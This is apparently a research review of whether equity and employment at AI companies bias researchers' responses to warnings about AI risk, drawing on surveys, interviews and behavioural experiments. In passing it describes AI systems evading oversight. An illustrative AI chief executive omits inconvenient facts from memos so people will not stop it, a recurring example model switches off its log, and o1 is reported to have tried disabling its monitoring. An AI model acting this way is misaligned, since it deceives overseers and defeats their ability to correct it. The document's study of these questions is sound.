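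Saccardo and Serra-Garcia then let advisers choose the order. About 30% would pay to see the evidence first, apparently to keep themselves honest, while 41% would pay to see the commission first. The computer granted each choice with 75% probability, so chance decided who got the order they wanted. Among advisers who got their choice, those who had asked to see the commission first were 19 to 20 percentage points more likely to recommend the product that paid them a commission than those who had asked to see the evidence first. There was no gap between the two groups among advisers who didn't get their choice.

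These two results let us roughly separate selection from the effect of the situation. Let s be the difference due to the kind of person and t the difference due to seeing the commission first. Among advisers who got their choice, those who wanted to see the commission first and those who wanted to see the evidence first differ by s + t, which is about 20 points. Among those who didn't, the difference is s − t, which is about zero, because the people who wanted to see the commission first saw the evidence first. If the two effects add, s and t are each about 10 points. The data don't establish that they add, but they suggest that the person and the situation can both matter, even over a few minutes.

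A researcher at an AI company knows about his shares long before he sees an evaluator's transcripts, so he always learns of the incentive before the evidence. The order is reversed for a doctoral student who works through the safety arguments before she has a job offer. The experiments therefore give some reason to show people the evidence before they join a company, provided that an early judgement lasts for years and not just for the length of an experiment.

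Most arguments about AI risk leave much more room for interpretation than a single coloured ball does, which should make self-serving readings easier. But researchers also have more reason to be careful, because they could be among the victims if they wrongly dismissed a warning about catastrophe, while the advisers' bad advice cost only a stranger a little money.

Larger stakes may not produce proportionally more bias. When Saccardo and Serra-Garcia reduced what advisers could gain, only 13% wanted to see the commission first, but raising the gain above its original level did not cause a similar increase in that share. They suggest that people who face a large enough reward feel less conflict about taking it, and so have less need to deceive themselves. A laboratory commission is weak evidence about millions of dollars in shares, but the result is a reason to doubt that a researcher with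 $3 million at stake is ten times as biased as one with $300,000.

### Job offers to the same person

In *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004), the economist Scott Stern used real job offers to separate selection from the employer's effect. He collected the offers that biologists received as they finished postdoctoral positions, and compared the salaries that different firms offered to the same person. Some of the firms let their researchers publish and follow their own questions, and others didn't. Stern found that the firms that allowed this freedom offered roughly a fifth to a quarter less.

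A comparison of employees could have hidden that discount. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an able biologist has offers of $100,000 from a firm that lets her publish and $125,000 from one that doesn't, while a less able biologist has offers of $76,000 and $95,000. Each would give up 20% of the higher salary to be able to publish. If the abler biologist takes the job with publishing and the other takes the job without it, the publishing firm pays its employee $5,000 more, but only because it hired the abler biologist. Comparing offers made to one person avoids this problem because her ability, training and tastes are the same for each offer.

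Stern's result supports selection rather than motivated reasoning, since some scientists care enough about open research to accept lower pay for it. If AI researchers who stay at universities similarly accept lower pay for independence, they might act on a warning more quickly than company researchers, even if companies had no effect on how their researchers respond. This explanation requires AI researchers to value independence as the biologists valued publishing, and to see universities as the place to find it. Some may instead accept a company's offer because it gives them better access to models.

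The design can't measure responses to warnings directly. Job offers can be compared before anyone accepts one, but nobody can observe how a researcher would have behaved in a job they turned down. The design could still improve a before-and-after study of researchers who change jobs, if everyone in the study held offers from both a company and a nonprofit. Those who chose the company and those who chose the nonprofit would at least have started out more alike than typical employees of the two organisations, since both employers had made offers to all of them.

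### Who pays for drug trials

Medicine has by far the most evidence on how funding relates to research findings. Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues (2017) reviewed it in *Industry Sponsorship and Research Outcome* for Cochrane, which produces systematic reviews of medical evidence. They gathered 75 papers that compared drug and medical device studies by funding source.

Manufacturer-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as independent ones to find that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach favourable overall conclusions (1.19 to 1.51). So if half of independent studies found that a product worked, about 64% of sponsored ones would. The evidence was too thin to tell whether sponsorship affected findings about harms.

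The sponsored studies did about as well as the others on most standard checks of quality, such as how they randomised patients, and better on blinding, which means keeping people unaware of who receives which treatment. The explanation may lie in choices that these checks miss, such as comparing a new drug with a weak rival or leaving an unwelcome study unpublished. Another, more innocent possibility is that companies pay for trials of drugs they already have good reason to think will work.

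This kind of finding is more about how organisations produce evidence than about what individual scientists believe. The part most relevant to individual judgement is that sponsored studies were less likely than other studies to have written conclusions that agreed with their results (a ratio of 0.83).

AI companies often respond to outside warnings by producing their own evidence, and the comparison is useful in those cases. Suppose a company reruns the evaluator's test on short coding tasks and reports a failure rate of 1%. That figure could be correct but misleading, because the model rarely switches off the log in such tasks. The medical result applies here only if company researchers have similar freedom to choose the test and decide what to publish. They probably have more, since drug trials usually follow a registered protocol that others can check. But a drug trial is normally part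 of an application to sell something, whereas a company may run an internal safety test because it wants to find the fault.

### Stock options and silence

The evidence so far mostly concerns what people believe, but Call, Kedia and Rajgopal (2016), in *Rank and File Employees and the Discovery of Misreporting*, studied whether equity keeps employees quiet about something they may already know. They found that US companies with financial reporting violations granted more stock options to ordinary employees while they were misreporting. Among these companies, those that granted more options were more likely to avoid a whistleblowing allegation.

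Options give employees an especially strong reason to protect the share price. An employee with 1,000 options to buy shares at $50 could make $20,000 if the shares trade at $70. If she exposes misreporting and the price falls to $50, she would make nothing. A colleague with 1,000 ordinary shares would also lose $20,000, but would still have shares worth $50,000. This supports the idea that equity gives employees more to lose by acting.

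The study can't prove that options discouraged whistleblowing. Companies choose how many to grant, and a company whose share price is rising on false figures may grant more because it is hiring quickly or its staff are eager to have them. Its employees may also have been more optimistic and less likely to notice anything wrong. Call, Kedia and Rajgopal's findings are consistent with companies deliberately discouraging whistleblowing, but equity could discourage it even if nobody planned it.

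The finding would apply to an AI company if staff expected a disclosure to lower the share price. They might plausibly expect this of a report that the company hid a dangerous fault from customers. It is much less clear that they would expect it of a general argument that advanced AI could escape human control, which investors have heard many times and may even take as a sign that the technology is powerful. Anthropic's restricted stock units behave more like ordinary shares than like options, so a fall in price doesn't usually make them worthless.

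### Who exposes fraud

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) traced who brought to light 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees made about 17% of the detections, compared with 10% for auditors and 7% for the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Journalists and industry regulators also mattered. Many of the people responsible for catching fraud knew less than the staff did, which supports the idea that access to information can make an employee more useful than an outsider.

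In 82% of the cases with a named employee whistleblower, the person alleged that the company had fired them, pushed them into quitting or significantly changed their duties. These are the whistleblowers' own accounts, and those who stayed anonymous may have fared better. The study also couldn't include employees who knew about a fraud and kept quiet, so it doesn't show how many people the prospect of retaliation deterred.

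Money can also encourage people to speak. Under the US False Claims Act, someone who exposes fraud against the government can receive part of the money recovered. The law mostly affects health care, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds there, compared with 14% in other industries. Health care differs from other industries in other ways, so the reward may not explain the whole gap, but the pattern fits the simple model of acting.

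A reward like this is hard to copy for most AI warnings. The whistleblower's payment comes out of money recovered through a court or settlement after a fraud. If an AI researcher persuades his company to delay a dangerous release, no harm occurs and there is nothing to recover. A fund could pay him anyway, but someone would have to decide whether the release would have been dangerous.

The same difficulty limits how well any of the fraud evidence applies to AI researchers. Fraud is a clear wrong, and an employee can often prove it with invoices or emails. Once she does, a regulator or court has a duty to respond. An AI warning is usually a forecast that informed people dispute. Suppose a researcher correctly estimates that a release has a 5% chance of causing a disaster. If the company goes ahead, there is a 95% chance that no disaster follows and his colleagues conclude that he was wrong.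 He is less likely to be vindicated than someone who exposes fraud, and he may have no legal protection, because he may not be reporting a crime. He might still act if he thinks the stakes are high enough.

Some AI warnings are much closer to fraud reports than others. If a company's safety framework promised a test before release and an employee has the email cancelling the test, she can prove the company broke its promise without forecasting anything. The missing log is a mixed case because the transcripts prove what the tested model did, but not that a stronger model would do the same when it mattered.

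## Studies of talking to AI researchers about risk

Experiments on students and investment advisers can show that a stake in the outcome biases judgement, but not how AI researchers react to safety arguments. A few people have discussed such arguments with AI researchers and recorded the results. They spoke mainly to academics and mostly presented general arguments rather than tests of a particular model. None of them had a comparison group of similar researchers who didn't have the conversation, so it is hard to tell how much of any later change the conversation caused.

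### The Gates interviews

The most detailed results come from Vael Gates's *Interviews*. In February and March 2022, Gates, then a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford University, interviewed 97 AI researchers over Zoom for 40 to 60 minutes each. Of these, 92 were selected at random from 2021 submissions to NeurIPS and ICML, two leading machine learning conferences, and the other five came through recommendations. In a talk about the early results, Gates (2022) said the invitation didn't mention risks from advanced AI because mentioning them could have biased the sample.

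Gates asked the researchers when, if ever, AI would be capable enough to do a job like a chief executive's, then presented two arguments. The alignment argument was that highly intelligent systems will not optimise exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. For example, an AI chief executive might be told to maximise profit without exploiting people, running out of money or causing side effects. Such goals are hard to express mathematically, so the AI might pursue something slightly different.

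The other argument, which Gates called instrumental incentives, was that instrumental convergence would make such systems resist being shut off, which is also dangerous. Suppose the AI chief executive needs human approval for its plans and notices that some fail because people stop it. It could succeed more often by leaving inconvenient facts out of the memo it writes for those people.

Of the 95 researchers who responded to the alignment argument, 55 said at some point that it was valid. For the instrumental incentives argument, 55 of 91 did. This is a lenient measure of acceptance, because it includes anyone who ever called the argument valid. Of the 95 who responded to the alignment argument, 58 called it invalid at some point, so at least 18 said both.

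Many of those who rejected the alignment argument thought engineers would solve the problem in the normal course of developing AI, or that testing would catch failures before release. Others said that designers wouldn't choose a dangerous objective, that alignment needn't be perfect, or that humans have alignment problems too. The most common objections to the argument about instrumental incentives were that designers would avoid creating them and that people or other AI systems would supervise the AI. Seventeen researchers said misuse of AI was a bigger problem.

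Gates was unconvinced that normal progress would solve alignment, given who is developing these systems and what their goals are. Gates also doubted that supervision would be enough, since an AI that reasons better than its supervisors could deceive them. Some of the researchers' objections are predictions about what developers will do that company researchers can check more easily than academics can.

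### What the researchers reported later

At the end of July 2022, five to six months after the interviews, 86 of the participants received an email with two yes-or-no questions about the interview's effects, and 82 replied. *Interviews* reports that 42 of them (51%) said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 (15%) said it caused them to take a new action at work.

People who reported a lasting effect on their beliefs may not have become more worried. Of the 47 people who had accepted the alignment argument and replied to the email, 45% reported a lasting effect. Judging from the totals, about 60% of the other 35 did. Some of those 35 may have remembered the argument as interesting but still rejected it. People who had accepted the argument were more likely to report a new action (19%, compared with about 9% of the others), but this is a difference between nine people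 and three, so it could easily be due to chance.

In the interview, all 12 people who took a new action had either said they would not work on alignment, meaning research on making AI systems do what people intend, or given no answer. Eleven people who had expressed interest in such work also answered the follow-up question, and none reported a new action. This would happen about 18% of the time if each of them had the same 15% chance of acting as the whole group, and about 4% of the time if they had the 25% chance of those who had said no. The result is a reason not to rely on what people say they will do, but it is too weak to show that interested people are less likely to act.

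The term "new action" is also unclear. Someone who was not free to change research topics could still have told a colleague about the problem or chosen a different project within the same field. Almost everyone who acted had never heard of AI alignment before the interview, which suggests that a conversation may be more likely to prompt action when the argument is new to the listener.

All of these figures are self-reported, and some people may have wanted to please a friendly interviewer. Several impressive AI models also came out in April and May 2022, between the interviews and the follow-up email. The email asked specifically about the interview, but people can't easily tell which of several events changed their minds. According to *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers* (Gates, 2022), 11 of the interviewees were paid volunteers. They did not receive the follow-up questions, so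 their payment can't explain the answers.

The study also took place before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Some interviewees said they would need to see examples of these problems in current systems before working on them. Outsiders can now offer such examples, including the test in which OpenAI's o1 model tried to disable its monitoring. The common objections and the number of people moved by a conversation could be quite different today.

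### Academics and company researchers

Sixty-six of the interviewees worked only in academia, 21 only in industry, seven in both and three at research institutes. Of the academics who responded to both arguments, 44% accepted both. Company researchers were slightly less likely to do so, but the difference was well within the margin of error. Academics were also somewhat more likely to say they were interested in alignment work or already did it (32% of those who answered).

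The sample was too small to detect anything but a very large difference between the sectors. For groups of n₁ and n₂ people, the smallest difference that a study has an 80% chance of detecting, at the usual 5% significance level, is roughly

2.8 × √(p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

where p is the share of people who accept both arguments. With p = 0.44, 66 academics and 21 company researchers, this comes to 0.35, or 35 percentage points. About 9% or 79% of company researchers would have had to accept both arguments for the study to be likely to notice a difference. A gap of 20 points, which would matter a great deal in practice, could easily have gone undetected. (A few people didn't respond to both arguments, so the real threshold is slightly higher.)

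The result on willingness to do the work is weaker still. Only 40 academics gave a usable answer, and the published totals imply that at most 18 company researchers did. With samples this small, the same formula gives a smallest detectable difference of at least 37 percentage points. The interviewer also tended not to ask this question of people who had rejected the arguments, so those who answered were not typical of either sector.

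Even a larger sample would have had trouble isolating the employer's effect. The largest group of interviewees was 38 doctoral students, so comparing academia with industry partly means comparing students with people who have finished their training. Half of the 28 people with an industry job worked at companies with more than 50,000 employees. OpenAI and Anthropic were far smaller at the time, so employees of these large companies may have had very different incentives from people at a company whose main business is building advanced AI. Gates recalled that the interviewees from OpenAI and DeepMind had heard of alignment, but the published analysis has no separate results for them.

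After the talk, someone asked whether the study had adjusted for researchers' incentives to be optimistic about AI, including money and enthusiasm. Gates hadn't particularly adjusted for these, but was surprised by how many researchers were pessimistic about AI's progress or worried about its effects. This is some evidence that working in AI doesn't make everyone optimistic, but it doesn't show how worried the researchers would have been without those incentives.

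The published analysis doesn't compare the sectors on the follow-up questions, so the study can't show whether company researchers were less likely than academics to change their beliefs or to act. Survey results also conflict on whether concern about risk differs by sector. A 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts found more concern in industry, while RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that about the same share of researchers in each sector named existential risk.

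### Which written arguments researchers liked

People who want to warn AI researchers often send them something to read. In a small pilot study, *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* (2022), Gates and Collin Burns had about 28 randomly selected authors from NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR read or watch eight pieces about AI safety, all in the same order. The participants rated each piece from 1 to 7 on how much they liked it, how far they agreed with it and how informative it was.

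| Author | Subject | Stage at which participants saw it | Overall place |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jacob Steinhardt | How AI systems change in kind as they grow | 2 | 1 |
| Vael Gates | The interviews, and the case for existential risk | 6 | 2–3 |
| Sam Bowman | Why language researchers should engage with safety | 1 | 2–3 |
| John Schulman | Frequent arguments about alignment | 7 | 4–5 |
| Stuart Russell | Myths about AI risk | 1 | 4–5 |
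| Paul Christiano | Current work on alignment | 5 | 6 |
| Ajeya Cotra | Why alignment could be hard with modern methods | 4 | 7 |
| Joe Carlsmith | Existential risk from AI that seeks power | 3 | 8 |

The participants tended to prefer technical pieces written by machine learning researchers for machine learning researchers. In their written comments, they asked for empirical evidence and disliked philosophical approaches, speculation and an emphasis on fear. Gates and Burns thought highly of the pieces by Christiano, Cotra and Carlsmith, which were also popular among effective altruists, whose movement has funded and staffed much of the work on AI risk. The participants' low ratings of these pieces suggest that an argument may not appeal to the recipient of a warning even if the sender finds it convincing.

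With so few participants, small differences in the ratings could easily arise by chance. For example, Steinhardt's pieces scored 5.7 on average for how much people liked them and Gates's talk scored 5.4, each with a standard error of 0.2. The fixed order of the materials may also have affected the results. Carlsmith's talk might have fared better if people had seen it after Christiano's overview of possible solutions.

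A more serious problem is that the study measured approval rather than persuasion. Steinhardt's pieces barely mention alignment and don't explicitly claim that AI could cause human extinction. One commenter on Gates and Burns's study guessed that a typical researcher would read Steinhardt's pieces and carry on as before, whereas someone who watched Gates's talk would at least learn that alignment is a real field and hear the basic arguments. Another commenter thought researchers objected to the claims in the lower-rated pieces rather than the writing. If so, a more technical version of the same claims wouldn't help much.

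The readers also disagreed about whether outreach should aim to persuade. One suggested starting with uncontroversial ideas and letting researchers work out the implications over several months. This alarmed another reader, because a technique that makes any conclusion more appealing works just as well for a false one. The objection is weaker when an outsider offers evidence that the recipient can check. If the evaluator in the missing-log case sends her transcripts and code, a technical presentation makes an error in her test easier to find.

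### What academics told Hobbhahn

*Lessons learned from talking to >100 academics about AI safety* (Hobbhahn, 2022) also reports a preference for technical arguments. Marius Hobbhahn, then a doctoral student in Tübingen, Germany, had spoken to between 100 and 200 academics, most of them doctoral students. The conversations ranged from brief chats at a poster to longer discussions and talks. He didn't record the answers systematically, so his lessons are one person's impressions.

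Most people were more open to the subject than he had expected, but they disliked alarmism and took him less seriously if he started with human extinction. He had more success when he began with a technical problem, such as the difficulty of understanding what happens inside a neural network. Extinction often came up anyway after half an hour or so. Researchers were also more likely to take a paper seriously than a blog post, even if the paper hadn't been peer reviewed.

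Hobbhahn found professors and postdoctoral researchers the most dismissive, although he had spoken to only a handful of professors. He suggested that their status depends on their existing field, which gives them a strong motive to stay in it. This resembles the motivated reasoning that owning shares might produce in a company researcher, although these researchers work at universities. He also suggested that senior academics had seen earlier waves of excitement about AI come to nothing, and that they may have been less inclined to listen to a student.

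Even academics who agreed that AI safety was a very big problem rarely changed their work. They knew they had to publish to stay in academia and that many colleagues didn't regard safety research as serious. Some preferred to describe their existing work as safety research without changing it much. Hobbhahn concluded that it was better to explain why some people work on the problem and then show researchers realistic ways to contribute.

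The PhD student who feared seeming like a crackpot described a similar pressure. Measuring the employer's effect on whether researchers act would require comparing this pressure with the pressure at a company, but Hobbhahn had no company researchers for that comparison.

Academics may have become easier to persuade since then, because AI has advanced so quickly. In a comment about a year later, Hobbhahn wrote that people seemed much more receptive to the arguments, though by then he was talking mainly to lawmakers, journalists and members of civil society. He guessed that fewer than one in ten meaningfully changed what they did.

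### Months of organised argument

A single conversation may be too short to change an expert's mind. The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how to improve forecasts, tested much longer discussions in 2022 and published the results in *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023). Over several months, 80 experts and 89 superforecasters (people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests) estimated the chances of various disasters. They made forecasts alone, discussed them in teams and revised them. The superforecasters and experts worked separately at first and then in mixed teams.

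The institute offered prizes for accurate forecasts and for persuasive explanations. It could not wait until 2100 to score forecasts about extinction, so for distant events it rewarded participants for predicting what the others would forecast. This gave participants a reason to understand the other side's arguments, but little direct reason to accept them.

The two groups' estimates hardly came any closer. At the end, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Some participants may have been right not to change their estimates, since nobody knows the true probability.

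In 2023 the institute tried a smaller, more intensive format called an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) describes how 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics spent eight weeks discussing the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The worried group's median estimate fell from about 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from about 0.1% to 0.12%.

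The participants also looked for questions whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar evaluator would find before 2030 that AI systems could copy themselves, gain resources and avoid being shut down. An outside warning might contain this sort of test result. The participants' answers implied that settling the question would, on average, close only about 5% of the gap between the groups.

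Most of the sceptics were superforecasters with no job at an AI company to protect, and they were still unconvinced after hearing the arguments at length. So if a researcher at Google DeepMind hears the same arguments and doesn't change his mind, his shares may not have influenced him. However, the groups disagreed mainly about long-term risk, and people might agree more readily about a fault in a particular model.

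### Approaches that may help

Four pieces of practical advice recur in this work, but nobody appears to have tested any of them separately on company staff. Gates's interviews included company researchers, and some may have been among the conference authors who rated the reading materials, but neither study reports how well a particular approach worked on company researchers.

One piece of advice is to send a technical peer. Gates suspected that an interviewer needs to be part of the researcher's community to some degree, and thought that friendliness and a Stanford position had helped. Hobbhahn thought becoming a doctoral student may have made academics trust him more. The materials study offers some support, because most of the best-liked pieces were by machine learning researchers. But the participants knew who had written each piece, so they may have been responding to the author's reputation,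 the technical content or both. Gates's talk also did well, although Gates was not an AI researcher. A better test would give two groups the same text under different authors' names.

The advice to offer a concrete problem close to the researcher's own work has broader support. Almost all the interviewees who were potentially interested in alignment said they needed to learn more, or wanted a specific question or an incentive to work on it. Hobbhahn found it most helpful to suggest something near a person's existing research, such as studying how to interpret neural networks for someone who trained them. This is still evidence about what people ask for, since neither Gates nor Hobbhahn compared researchers who received a concrete problem with others who didn't.

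It should be easy to apply this advice to the missing log. The evaluator could ask the company researcher to run her 500 tasks on the next version of the model and tell her whether the behaviour becomes more common. He would know what to do and could finish in a few days. But he might need a manager's permission to share the result, whereas an academic usually wouldn't.

The most data come from one-to-one conversations. Arkose, a nonprofit that tried to involve experienced machine learning professionals in safety research, held individual calls with 311 of them between December 2023 and June 2025. It reported that 78% said the first call had accelerated their involvement in AI safety.

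The 78% figure probably overstates the effect. On an earlier funding page, Arkose reported that only 52% of professionals completed the feedback form after their call. If the same share answered throughout and none of the non-respondents became more involved, the figure would fall to about 41% of everyone who had a call. According to an earlier description of the survey, Arkose asked people how much they thought the call would change their involvement, so their answers were predictions. In Gates's study, the people who expressed interest in alignment work did not go on to report new actions.

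Arkose also sent a short form six months later and reported that people had taken a variety of concrete actions, but it didn't publish its full analysis. It considered speeding up a senior researcher's involvement by one to three months a great outcome, a more modest aim than changing someone's career. Each call cost Arkose about $1,000 in total, so the cost per person who expected to become more involved would be roughly $1,300 to $2,500, depending on how the people who skipped the form would have answered. Arkose later closed for lack of funding. By then Gates had moved to FAR.AI, another AI safety nonprofit, but no comparable results from FAR.AI's outreach are known.

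Arkose's overall figures combine professors with company staff. It aimed to bring people into safety research, which is different from persuading them to ask their own employers to delay a release. A company researcher may be glad to spend an hour on a private call but unwilling to raise the matter with his manager.

The easiest advice to follow is to ask at the end of a conversation whether the person has changed their mind about anything. In Gates's study, 24 of the 58 people who answered this question said yes. Months later, those who said yes were much more likely to report a lasting effect on their beliefs (a correlation of 0.49, where 1 is a perfect match). None of the 19 people who said no and replied to the follow-up reported a new action, but about 37% reported a lasting effect on their beliefs.

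The answer may help an outsider decide whom to contact again, but there is no evidence that asking the question changes anyone's mind. The interviewer tended to skip the question with people who seemed frustrated or unlikely to have changed their minds, so 41% is too high an estimate for researchers in general. Company staff might also answer less openly, particularly if they think their employer could learn their views. An evaluator who wants to know whether a company researcher has taken her warning seriously would learn more by asking what he plans to do next and checking a month later whether he did it.

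## Surveys and interviews: what company researchers believe and what stops them acting

Few of the people in the outreach studies worked at the companies that build the most advanced AI models. Surveys can include more of these companies' researchers and compare their beliefs with those of academics. Interviews can then show what happened when people inside companies tried to act. Participants in both chose their employers, so any difference between companies and universities may come from who chooses to work at each, not from the employer's influence.

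### Beliefs in the AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts has surveyed machine learning researchers several times about the possible outcomes of advanced AI. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2023 survey, which went to people who had published at six leading AI venues in 2022. The survey received 2,778 responses, equal to 15% of the number of working email addresses.

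For one question, participants had to assume that machines would eventually do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, then divide 100% among five possible long-run outcomes for humanity. These are the median answers.

| Outcome for humanity | Industry | Academia |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Extremely good | 12.75% | 10% |
| On balance good | 30% | 25% |
| Neutral | 20% | 20% |
| On balance bad | 15% | 15% |
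| Extremely bad, such as human extinction | 5% | 5% |

Company researchers were slightly more hopeful than academics but gave the worst outcome the same median probability. A stake in AI's success could produce this pattern by making people more optimistic without making them deny the danger. Another possible explanation is that optimists are more likely to join companies. The differences are small, though, and the paper doesn't test whether they could be due to chance.

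The two groups may have differed in how worried they were despite their equal medians, because a median can stay the same while many answers change. Between 2022 and 2023, the share of all respondents who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%, and the mean fell from 14% to 9%, but the median stayed at 5%. A gap of that size between company and university researchers could also leave their medians equal.

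AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) reportedly found more concern in industry than in academia, but the 2023 medians don't repeat that finding. The earlier survey was much smaller, with 738 responses and a response rate of about 17%, so a split by employer would have been less reliable. Its respondents also disagreed widely, and a quarter of them put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at zero. These researchers are therefore likely to react very differently to the same warning, whoever employs them.

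Question wording affected the 2023 medians more than employer type did. Grace and colleagues randomly gave each participant one of three questions about human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median was 5% when the question was about future AI advances in general, but 10% when it was about people being unable to control AI. Loss of control is only one way AI could cause extinction, so extinction by that route can't be more likely than extinction from AI overall. The median extinction answer was 5% for both employer groups.

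Where respondents had studied also made more difference to their answers than where they worked. The median estimate of the chance of extinction was 10% among those who had graduated in Asia and 5% among those who had done so in Europe or North America.

The survey doesn't settle whether people who have thought more about the subject are more worried. If they are, a company researcher might worry more simply because he has thought about it more. The median estimate of the chance of extinction was 9% among people who had thought a lot about the effects of smarter-than-human machines and 5% among those who had thought little. But the figures on extremely bad outcomes conflict. In one table, 71% of the people who had thought a lot gave such outcomes more than a 10% chance, while in another, the median for people who had thought more was 5%. These figures can't both be right if they describe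 the same people, since a median of 5% means that at least half answered 5% or less.

Worried researchers may have been more willing to take part. AI Impacts tried to reduce this problem in 2022 by usually paying participants and not mentioning AI risk in the invitation, according to its *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* The 2023 survey used a similarly vague invitation and offered $50. These precautions make a large bias less likely, but company researchers and academics may still have had different reasons for ignoring the email.

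"Industry" is also a broad category that can include someone who improves a retailer's product recommendations as well as someone who trains models at OpenAI. If commercial laboratories affect their researchers' beliefs, the effect could be hidden in results for the whole group.

### Beliefs by type of work

Field's 2025 survey separated people who worked on AI safety from other academics and from industry staff. Field emailed 1,090 people, and about 10% responded. Before a reading experiment, participants rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Several statements concerned artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defined as AI that does scientific and technical research better than the best human scientists.

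| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
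| Technical AI researchers should consider catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Industry staff were more likely than academics to call catastrophic risks overstated, but less likely to say that AGI was too far away to worry about or that safety work wasted time. The first row alone could therefore be used to argue that companies make people complacent, and the fifth alone to argue the opposite.

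The sample is too small to support either reading. The standard error of a difference between two group averages, which measures how much it would typically vary by chance, is roughly

s × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

where s is the spread of individual answers and n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the groups. For the statement that risks are overstated, s was 1.19. With 57 academics and 14 industry staff, the counts that best fit the published percentages, the standard error is about 0.35. The actual difference was 0.30, and a difference usually has to be about twice its standard error before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

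Safety researchers differed from academics by 1.70 on the same statement, more than three times the standard error even though there were fewer than ten safety researchers. Most of them had taken part in an AI safety fellowship, so they were probably worried before they took their current jobs. The difference therefore probably reflects selection, and it is much larger than any the survey found between universities and industry.

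Field also asked how soon people should build AGI. About 36% of the industry group (five of only 14 people) wanted more powerful systems as fast as possible, compared with 23% of academics.

### Researchers at the leading companies

The interviews by Field and colleagues give more direct evidence about people at AI companies. Of the 25 participants, seven worked at xAI, Meta, Google DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic, another four had left one of these companies, and nine were academics. The interviews took place in August and September 2025 and lasted 40 to 60 minutes.

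Company researchers mostly thought that gradual improvements would lead to AI systems that could automate AI research, while academics more often saw fundamental obstacles. Twenty of the 25 participants called automating AI research one of the most severe and urgent AI risks, and those who expressed little concern were mostly academics. One company researcher found it "ironic" that academics seemed less informed than many members of the public.

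These researchers' leaders already encouraged them to discuss the risk, so their concern may have come from inside the company. They were not reacting to an outside warning, and they might still have dismissed an outsider who raised a different risk or asked the company to delay a release.

Funding may also discourage academics from discussing this subject. One company researcher said people in a university felt they would "lose funding or something" if they talked about it. He was describing someone else's workplace, but his account fits what the academics said about the risk to their reputations. If both are right, academics can find it harder to express a belief that a commercial laboratory encourages.

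How Field and colleagues recruited participants could account for much of the difference. Of the 182 people they invited, 25 agreed to take part. Ten came through recommendations or contacts from a training programme for AI safety researchers, and others had written papers on AI improving itself. A company researcher with no interest in the subject had little reason to spend an hour on it. They also looked for people with opposing views, which widens the range of opinion but doesn't make the sample representative.

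Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, helped sort the participants' positions for the charts, and one author developed the interview themes alone. Only seven participants were current company researchers, so moving one or two of them to another category could noticeably change the comparison.

None of the 14 core interview questions was about pay or shares. Three participants brought up the conflict between commercial incentives and safety anyway, but the study can't show whether researchers with more unvested equity were less worried than others.

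The three studies can all be right about the people they reached. Industry as a whole may resemble academia, while the few companies closest to automating AI research contain an unusually concerned group. But leogao guesses that most of his colleagues at OpenAI, one of those companies, don't take existential risk seriously. People with that view would have been less likely to accept an invitation to this kind of interview.

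### Why a concerned researcher may not want to act

Someone can take the danger seriously and still think the work should continue. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from AI that outperforms people at every task were more likely than bad ones. Nearly half of these optimists, or about a third of all respondents, also gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance.

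Respondents also disagreed about whether AI progress should slow down. When asked what rate of global progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic, about 35% chose slower, 38% chose faster and 27% chose the current speed. An outsider who asks for a pause is therefore asking for something many researchers don't want, including some who agree that AI could be catastrophic.

The survey found a similar gap between recognising a problem and wanting to work on it. After reading Stuart Russell's version of the alignment argument, more than half of participants said it pointed to a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57% thought the problem was harder than others in AI. Yet they didn't generally think it was more valuable to work on now than other problems. Researchers with these views could continue their usual projects without acting against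 their beliefs.

Many researchers also think public fears about AI come from ignorance, which is another difficulty for outsiders. About 55% of the 671 respondents to a question on this said that concerns about future AI risks were due to misunderstandings of AI research "to a large extent" or "almost entirely". A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 5% could still assume that a stranger who gives the same figure doesn't understand the subject. The missing-log evaluator may avoid some of that suspicion by sending transcripts, which show that she has worked with the model.

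Survey answers can also make people seem more consistent than they are. In Field's survey, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% agreed that such risks were generally overstated. If everyone answered both questions, at least a fifth agreed with both. These beliefs are compatible, since someone may think a risk deserves attention but gets too much. An outsider who heard only the first answer would overestimate that person's willingness to help.

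Disagreement about the remedy can also stop people from acting. Field and colleagues found participants divided over red lines, limits that should trigger a major response from developers or governments if an AI system crosses them. One company researcher thought it would be "a nightmare" to verify that everyone was following the rules. Another said that any fixed threshold would look "pretty silly" in hindsight, and that a ban could prevent useful progress.

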